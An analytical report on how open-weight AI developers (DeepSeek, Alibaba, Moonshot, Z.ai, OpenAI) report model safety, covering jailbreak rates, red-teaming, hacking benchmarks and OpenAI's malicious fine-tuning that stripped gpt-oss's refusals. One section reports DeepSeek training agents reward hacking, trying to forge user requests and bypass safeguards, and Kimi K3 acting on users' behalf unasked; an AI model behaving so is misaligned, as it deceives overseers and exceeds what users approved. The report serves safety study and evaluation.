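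The pairs therefore suggest that American companies decide how much to report mainly by a model's capability, and seldom report more because its weights will be public. Closed models are not always well documented either. Kitson notes that Meta provided no performance data for Muse Wonder, its most advanced model.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report when they release one, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and their release reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The state can seek penalties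 of up to $1 million per violation.

The law applies the same requirements to open-weight models as to other models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers releasing weights for download. The law does not require tampering tests, so a developer could comply by summarising tests of the unmodified model.

Many open models fall below the threshold. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model of Glimmer's size would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach it. Developers of recent models have typically reported training on tens of trillions. Meta's assessment of Glimmer was therefore probably voluntary under this law as well as under its own framework.

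SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, but it is unclear how California would enforce it against a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no office in the state and only posts weights online. The law may not yet apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI anyway, because Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

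## DeepSeek's safety reporting from R1 to V4

DeepSeek published its fullest account of a model's safety in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights of R1. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak prompts without the filter used in the company's app. The main report on V4, a much stronger model, has no section on safety.

### The first R1 paper

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It has no safety section, but DeepSeek mentioned that it rewarded harmless answers as well as helpful ones in the last stage of training, and that R1 refused more questions afterwards. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score on a test of factual questions in Chinese to these refusals.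 R1 scored 63.7%, compared with 68.0% for its predecessor, V3.

DeepSeek reported only one effect of R1's safety training, a lower score on an ordinary benchmark, so readers could not tell how often the model refused harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions.

### What the Nature version added

In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement contains a safety report of about eleven pages. DeepSeek compared R1 with leading models on six public safety benchmarks, then wrote its own test to cover safety more evenly.

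The in-house test has 28 subcategories in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. On a sample of answers, its labels matched human judgements more than 95% of the time.

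The subcategories include pornography, cults, threats to national security, trade secrets and marital ethics. They resemble the risks in China's filing standard much more than the weapons and hacking evaluations in an American system card. Cybercrime and drug manufacture appear, but the test checks only whether the model's answer is acceptable, not whether its help would work.

DeepSeek also combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates, and translated the test into 50 languages.

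### The filter around the hosted model

DeepSeek ran these tests on R1 alone and on R1 with the "risk control system" from its own service. The system works in three steps:

1. Software compares the user's message with a list of keywords.
2. If a word matches, the software sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven safety standards to apply.
3. V3 names any standards that the answer breaks, and the system decides whether to withdraw it.

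The first step is the weak point, because a harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3.

The Nature supplement includes the full instructions that V3 receives, so any business running R1 can copy them when building a similar system, which DeepSeek recommends. The supplement only describes the keyword list, so a business would have to write its own.

### Results with and without the filter

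| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Rejections, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Rejections, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
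| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

R1 was about as safe as its closed rivals with the filter on, but had the worst results in the table on both kinds of question without it. People who download the weights get the unfiltered model, so the two rows for R1 show how DeepSeek's app differs from its open release.

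DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing these unflattering figures, but its summary of them is too favorable. It describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where the two models are about three points apart, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is also uneven because, as DeepSeek notes, its figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies apply.

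DeepSeek also writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well". With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers to these questions were unsafe, but without it 28.9% were, the highest rate of any model tested.

The lack of a filter does not fully explain the jailbreak results. DeepSeek argues that open models are more exposed because local copies have no risk control system. But Qwen2.5, which it also counts as an open model, did about as well as GPT-4o. V3 without a filter was also far more resistant than R1, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Something in R1's later training seems to have made it much easier to jailbreak.

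China's filing standard, which took effect two months after the Nature paper, calls for at least 90% of a model's unfiltered answers to be safe. If rejections count as safe, about 75% of R1's answers to DeepSeek's direct questions were safe. R1 could still have passed an official assessment, because DeepSeek's questions may have been harder.

Among the public benchmarks, R1 did worst on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It scored 89.3 out of 100 with the filter and 35.0 without. DeepSeek attributes the weakness to copyright, giving the example of R1 writing out the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. But copyright accounts for only 100 of HarmBench's 400 published text tasks, so a model that failed all of those and no others would score 75. Unless DeepSeek used a different mix of tasks, R1 without the filter must have failed many requests unrelated to copyright.

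R1's visible reasoning was another source of failures. Unfiltered R1 scored 58.0 on HarmBench with its reasoning hidden and 23 points lower with it shown. An app that displays the reasoning may therefore show users harmful material even when the final answer is acceptable.

DeepSeek also tested R1 in 50 languages, giving five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, against 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No language scored below 60%, DeepSeek's threshold for high risk. Under this scoring, a program that rejected every question would get 80%, more than R1 without the filter.

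### The admission about fine-tuning

DeepSeek later added an ethics and safety statement to *DeepSeek-R1*, acknowledging that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". This is the central worry about open weights, but DeepSeek's safety report includes no test of a fine-tuned R1, so readers can't tell from it how much effort it takes to compromise those protections.

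The statement also warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. To support this claim about dangerous capability, DeepSeek would have needed an uplift study like Meta's for Llama 3, but the safety report has no such study for explosives, biological weapons or hacking.

According to the Nature supplement, DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 47% of them in chemistry and 31% in biology. About 17,000 questions were therefore in the two fields where governments worry most about weapons. Most were probably harmless exam questions, and practising them doesn't teach anyone to grow a pathogen. But they show that DeepSeek set out to make R1 better at these subjects, which is a good reason to check what else the improvement made possible.

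The safety report also leaves out six smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Few people own a computer that can run the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so many individuals would have run the smaller models at home instead. Since fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken refusals, results for R1 or for the original Qwen and Llama models may not apply to these smaller models.

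### The part peer review played

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the model's training data and safety, and toned down its descriptions of R1 as humanlike. In January it had celebrated an "aha moment" in which the model stopped to reconsider its approach. In the paper's supplement, it cautions that it engineered R1's first-person reasoning style, which may lead users to trust the model too much.

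The comparison models support the idea that much of the safety report was new. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released by Anthropic in February 2025, a month after R1, and DeepSeek took most of its public benchmark results from an independent leaderboard in April. These comparisons, at least, came too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

Peer review may have led DeepSeek mainly to publish its safety tests rather than to start testing. DeepSeek describes its in-house test as a way to monitor the overall safety of its models, which suggests it was already using the test. The filter was also already part of its service.

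One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that a system's risks become very hard to judge if developers do not share this kind of information. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the Nature article, is more critical, listing limited safety evaluations among the article's faults and calling for independent audits. Both views are reasonable, since the report was a large improvement on January's paper but still omitted the tests that matter most for open weights.

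### V4: a stronger model and a thinner record

DeepSeek published the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with preview versions of two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. The report runs to more than 40 pages before its references, and none of its headings mentions safety, misuse or safeguards. Its sections cover architecture, computing infrastructure, training and performance, including performance on real tasks in Chinese writing, search, office work and coding.

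The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek had reported no biological or cyber evaluation of V4. The V4 report's table of contents is consistent with that finding, since it lists no such evaluation. A brief remark about safety could appear under another heading, but a proper evaluation would almost certainly have its own.

DeepSeek compared V4's general abilities with its rivals' in detail. It estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic published biological and cyber evaluations of Opus 4.5 when it released the model. If DeepSeek's comparison is accurate, there is reason to want the same evaluations of V4.

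Cost is unlikely to have kept DeepSeek from running more safety tests, since AISI's later network tests of V4-Pro were cheap to run. DeepSeek would have needed to build or borrow suitable network tests, but it could have rerun the 1,120 questions and jailbreak templates from its R1 study for very little money.

California's SB 53 would not have required DeepSeek to report more about V4-Pro's safety. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the law's threshold.

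DeepSeek also released V4 without journal review. It had published detailed safety results for R1 when a journal was examining its work, but left such results out of the main report on V4, its next major flagship. One case cannot prove that reviewers prompted DeepSeek to publish the R1 results.

### Agents that cheat in training

DeepSeek has been more open about one kind of failure, reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. In the January 2025 paper, DeepSeek explained that it scored the answers of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, using fixed rules, such as checking whether a mathematical answer was correct. It avoided using a neural network to score them because the model might learn to exploit the scorer.

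By September 2026 the problem had become more serious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper on agents learning to exploit loopholes in their training systems, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026). The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, adds that agents tried to get answers through unintended channels and that some tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards. DeepSeek responded by tightening access controls.

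This disclosure is valuable because it concerns DeepSeek's real training system rather than an experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour. Trying to forge a user's request is also more worrying than taking a shortcut in a coding exercise, because an agent that succeeded in forging one in an office could give itself permission to do something its user never approved.

Anyone deciding whether to download a DeepSeek model would benefit most from knowing whether the behaviour persists in the published weights. Tighter access controls protect DeepSeek's own computers, but a business running the model on its own network would still face the behaviour unless DeepSeek also trained it out.

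### Testing that the public cannot see

DeepSeek has said that it regularly tests its systems and updates its safeguards, according to the Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. This is believable because the R1 supplement describes a working test that DeepSeek could run on any new model. The lack of a safety section in the V4 report is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek did no testing.

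DeepSeek's statement is also poor evidence that it tested for severe harm, because the one internal test it has described measures only whether a model answers improper questions.

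## What Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax reports say about safety

Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish long accounts of their open-weight models' training and performance, but little about misuse. Moonshot has published the most on misuse. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) has a short section on red-teaming, and in October 2026 the company published figures on how much it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, yet the model card, *GLM-5.3*, has no safety section.

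| Model and document | Safety content | Results on severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, technical report, May 2025 | Brief mention of labelling training data for safety | None |
| MiniMax-M1, technical report, June 2025 | None | None |
| Kimi K2, technical report, July 2025 | Red-teaming section, with three rival models for comparison | Refusals only |
| Kimi K3, launch post, July 2026 | Warning that the model may act without being asked | None |
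| GLM-5.3, model card, August 2026 | None | Three hacking benchmarks, presented as capability scores |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, launch post, October 2026 | Section on hacking | Exploit-writing score with and without data removal |

None of these developers reported a tampering test for the models in the table, or a test of practical help with biological weapons.

### Qwen's separate filter

Alibaba's Qwen3 report covers the model's training and its scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding. On safety, Alibaba says it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data for safety and other properties, but doesn't explain what it counted as unsafe or how much data it removed.

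Alibaba put most of its safety work into Qwen3Guard, a separate family of open-weight models released in September 2025. The models label prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label lets each business decide how strict to be. One version checks complete answers, while another checks the text as the main model generates it, so that an app can stop a harmful answer before it is finished. The categories include violence, self-harm, personal data and politically sensitive topics.

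The Qwen3Guard report is much more detailed about safety than the Qwen3 report, but it mainly measures how well the Qwen3Guard filter recognises harmful text. A hospital running Qwen3 could benefit from the filter, but the filter's accuracy doesn't measure what Qwen3 can do without it. Alibaba also used the filter's classifications to train a small Qwen3 model to answer more safely. This is more relevant to open-weight models because the change stays in the model when people download it.

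Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen probably has little legal force. The policy is absent from the model cards, and Alibaba releases most Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify a work. Chae and colleagues argue that these rights are incompatible with a separate list of forbidden uses, and that the licence is likely to override the policy where the two conflict. They add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a company links to without giving users proper notice.

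### MiniMax and Xiaomi

The MiniMax-M1 report describes a faster way for the model to process long texts and a new reinforcement learning method. MiniMax tested M1 on mathematics, coding, long documents and factual accuracy, but reported no safety tests. The model card for its successor, M2, released in October 2025, is similar, with benchmark scores and instructions for running the model.

The phone maker Xiaomi, a newcomer to language models, followed the same pattern when it released its first open-weight model, MiMo-7B, in spring 2025. The technical report covers mathematics and code and has no safety evaluation. A short screening test would have been enough, since a model with 7 billion parameters was far from the frontier.

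### Red-teaming Kimi K2

Moonshot tested K2 with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, and compared it with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The tests covered harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. The tool first made each request plainly, then disguised it, for example by encoding the text or building up to the request over several turns. People reviewed the answers.

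K2 resisted one type of automated jailbreak better than its rivals when asked for harmful content. A gradual attack generally worked better against all four models. Moonshot used only three prompts in each language for each combination of topic and attack, so a single bad answer could change a result considerably. The topics included chemical and biological weapons, but Moonshot checked only whether answers were unacceptable, not whether they gave practical help.

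A South Korean test illustrates how much these results depend on the set-up. The telecoms company SK Telecom wrote 224 hostile prompts in Korean for its own open-weight model, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes results for two Chinese models. In 78% of the prompts, the attacker worked towards the harmful request over several messages. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 21.9% of the 224 prompts succeeded against Qwen3.5 and 66.1% against GLM-5.1. Yet GLM-5.1 had the highest score on AIR-Bench, one of the two Stanford safety benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's index.

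SK Telecom's own model did best, at 12.1%, but the company wrote the prompts, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The gap between the two Chinese models is less likely to reflect bias, because SK Telecom had no obvious reason to favour either. It suggests that GLM-5.1 handles direct requests well but is much easier to manipulate in a long conversation, at least in Korean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the choice of testers, the number of attack rounds and the tools available can all change a red team's findings.

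### Kimi K3's launch

Moonshot moved away from this kind of reporting when it announced the much stronger K3 a year later. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), has no safety section. Moonshot held back the weights for about ten days for technical reasons, saying it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to ensure a reliable rollout. The technical report came out with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so outsiders could not read it before the weights were released.

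Moonshot does disclose one safety problem in the post, under limitations. It trained K3 heavily on long, difficult tasks, so the model may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are unclear. The company advises users to write stricter limits into the model's instructions, which is useful advice for a business that gives K3 access to its files or email. The advice would be more useful if Moonshot also reported how often K3 oversteps.

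Moonshot notes in a footnote that when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its private coding benchmark, 10% of the tasks triggered OpenAI's safeguard against hacking. Some of those were probably false alarms, but Moonshot was still measuring K3 on tasks that a competitor's filter treated as potentially dangerous, and it reported the results only as coding performance.

K3's model card also does not disclose the specific training datasets or how Moonshot collected them, according to NVIDIA, which lists the model on its own platform.

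### Moonshot's cuts to hacking skills

Moonshot was much more open about K3.1 Pro, which it built by training K3 further. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as that training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

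Moonshot then measured the effect of the data removal on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with its normal defences on. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the data removal.

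This comparison is valuable because it isolates the effect of a single safeguard, which developers rarely do. The effect was small. Successes, which matter more to an attacker than failures, fell by only about a tenth, although the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro also remained better at these tasks than K3, so the extra training added more hacking ability than removing the data took away.

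Moonshot also gave a rule for its decision. It aims not to publish the weights of a model that would be better at hacking than any existing model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The rule is clear, and other developers could adopt it. Its weakness is that it uses closed models as the baseline. K3.1 Pro could be weaker than all of them and still be the best hacking model that anyone can use without filters or account checks. Moonshot's argument that open models help defenders inspect neglected software is reasonable, but it must be weighed against that possibility.

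The figures also don't account for tampering. An attacker could collect public reports of software flaws and train the missing skills back in. Moonshot's 90.5% gives a rough idea of the result, because it comes from a similar model that was trained on the data. A determined attacker might do better, since Moonshot had not tried to make that version as good at hacking as possible.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the model is now on Hugging Face, so outsiders can measure its hacking ability. They cannot check how much the data removal achieved without the unfiltered version, and publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the removal.

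### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

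*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI is sympathetic to Z.ai, having written a risk framework with its staff, but the claim is consistent with the record. Moonshot had delayed K3's weights a month earlier without mentioning safety.

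Z.ai described three layers of protection. It screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and trains the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are included in the released weights, and users can undo them. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release.

The delay was therefore useful mainly for what Z.ai could learn and for the head start it gave defenders, who could repair some software in two weeks. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. But it did not explain in the model card what the partners found, what it changed as a result, or what would have made it wait longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic chose a lasting restriction instead,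 requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model's licence as the permissive MIT licence, but IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that some companies hosting the model must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a certain amount. If the second account is right, Z.ai has kept some influence over large hosts, which serve many users and can run filters, but none over a person using a private copy. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

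Z.ai also left the origin of the hacking ability unclear. In the model card, it calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as training expanded. Yet Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both can be true, but the origin matters because a developer can leave out a skill it taught deliberately next time, but has to search for the cause if the skill was a side effect, as Moonshot did.

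### From a benchmark score to safety evidence

In February 2026, Z.ai reported that GLM-5 solved 43.2% of the tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, and in August it reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3. These are among the few public figures on dangerous capabilities from any Chinese developer, but Z.ai presented them as achievements. To use such a score as safety evidence, a developer would also have to report a threshold, a baseline, its elicitation effort (how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities) and the decision it made based on the result.

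Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 already contains some of the material. The table below covers CyberGym and ExploitGym, a harder benchmark of 869 tasks in which the model must exploit a flaw.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym tasks solved in 2 hours | ExploitGym tasks solved in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 105 | 130 |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 83.8% | 181 | 247 |
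| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 216 | 293 |

Z.ai did not publish a score threshold for stopping or delaying a release. A rule set in January to hold back any model that solved more than half of CyberGym would have allowed the release of GLM-5 but not GLM-5.2. Z.ai gave no public safety reason for delaying GLM-5.2, but it gave one for delaying GLM-5.3, which scored only 7.3 points higher on CyberGym. The rise on ExploitGym was far steeper, from 39 tasks to 130, and may have been what worried the company, but readers cannot confirm this.

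CyberGym would also be a poor benchmark for setting a threshold now. All five models in the table score between 77% and 85% on it, though the best of them solves more than seven times as many ExploitGym tasks as the weakest. GLM-5.3 leads Fable 5 on CyberGym by about 11 of 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran the test once, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

**Elicitation.** Z.ai describes its method well. On CyberGym, it let GLM-5.3 reason at maximum effort with no time limit, removed the records of past code changes that might reveal the answer, and blocked access to most of the internet. But it counted only the first attempt at each task, while a real attacker can keep trying. Extra time also helped Kimi K3, which solved almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours as in two.

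Further training makes a larger difference. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to its later training. That training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks the model could solve in six hours. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could have attempted something similar. A score for GLM-5.2 as released was therefore a poor guide to what it could do after others trained it further. An attacker with less money than Z.ai would probably have achieved less, but only a tampering test could indicate how much less.

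Whether GLM-5.3 adds much risk depends on the benchmark used to compare it with Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. GLM-5.3 scored only 4.5 points higher on CyberGym, but it solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours. A developer could play down the danger by publishing only the CyberGym comparison. Z.ai deserves credit for publishing both, though it presented them as evidence of progress.

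The comparison with closed models is less straightforward because Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a fallback. Moonshot noted that this may have lowered Fable 5's scores in one of Moonshot's own coding tests. If the same happened here, Z.ai's comparison with GLM-5.3 understates what Fable 5 can do without its safeguards. The card also lacks a human baseline, so readers cannot tell whether 130 exploits would take a skilled student or a professional team.

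GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, another benchmark on the card. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so the results are less certain, and NIST gave a wider margin of error when it used ExploitBench alone to estimate Kimi K3's hacking ability.

Z.ai could have connected these figures to its release decision in a few sentences. For example, it might have said that it would keep the weights private if a version fine-tuned for hacking solved more than 200 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, that the fine-tuned version solved 160, and that the security partners agreed with the release. The figures of 160 and 200 are invented, but real ones would let readers judge whether the limit was sensible and whether Z.ai had kept to it. The company had already built the test environment and run the original model through it, so the main extra work would have been the fine-tuning.

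### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed research institute that also develops open-weight models, does report on severe risks in this way. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI and a technical report applying the framework. The laboratory tested leading Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, manipulation, deception and self-replication.

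The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each area. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for automating AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

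The cyber finding is now out of date, because it predates GLM-5.3 by more than a year. The report still shows that a state-backed Chinese institution can publish detailed evaluations of severe risks and name the models it tested. However, the institution was not responsible for deciding whether to release most of those models. Alibaba and DeepSeek had already published the weights of theirs, and a yellow rating could not reverse that.

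## Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) is OpenAI's name for training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, to estimate the worst that others could do with its weights. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, and the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold in biology and hacking. This result was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss at the time, but it does not limit what people can do with the weights later. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

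### Why tests of the shipped model fall short

OpenAI has a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss scored zero as shipped because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further in biology, the model scored higher than the experts.

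A score of zero could mean that a model refuses to answer or lacks the ability. Testers can often tell which by using jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with rival models. But a jailbreak only reveals what the model can already do, and someone with the weights can also train it to do new things. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, tests of the released version understate the risk most for the largest models.

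A worst-case estimate depends on who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues describe four groups:

- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, and leave the weights alone.
- Skilled developers fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

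OpenAI assumed an attacker near the top of this list, with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. It also assumed that the attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense because anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

The attacker's assumed seven-figure budget would roughly cover the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b. Training took 2.1 million GPU-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which comes to $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount on the study.

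### How OpenAI made the model more dangerous

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with existing models and how much an attacker could improve it. They worked on a near-final version of the larger model. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from that category's threshold and was unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

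The first kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

The second kind of fine-tuning built up the model's skills in one field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions, with extra training on finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release any of the resulting models.

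### Biology

In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues used four sets of questions as a substitute for testing novices, and compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
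|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Better | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a group consensus | Between the two | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
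| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Significantly better |

The model was better at answering biology questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. Troubleshooting matters more to a novice with a dangerous plan, because written instructions rarely cover everything that can go wrong in a laboratory.

The shortfall on ProtocolQA is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42%, putting them all at least 12 points below the 54% mark. With 108 questions, the margin of error is about nine points.

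SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. This is worrying because attackers with far less money than OpenAI assumed could do both, and might get much of the same result.

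### Hacking

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the untuned version was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, and no model succeeded without hints.

OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. A model with a true success rate of about 10% would still fail all 30 about one time in twenty. But a rate that high is unlikely on any of the networks, since every model failed on all five.

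The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in these tests, so the training had little suppressed ability to unlock. Web access hardly helped, because the model usually chose not to search, and when it did, the results were seldom useful. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

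### From the results to the release

Wallace and colleagues reported that their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but did not claim to settle how risky it was. That judgment fell to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model was not "High" in either field. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision in its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and concludes instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

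OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. It began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned version, so the answer might have been different a few weeks earlier.

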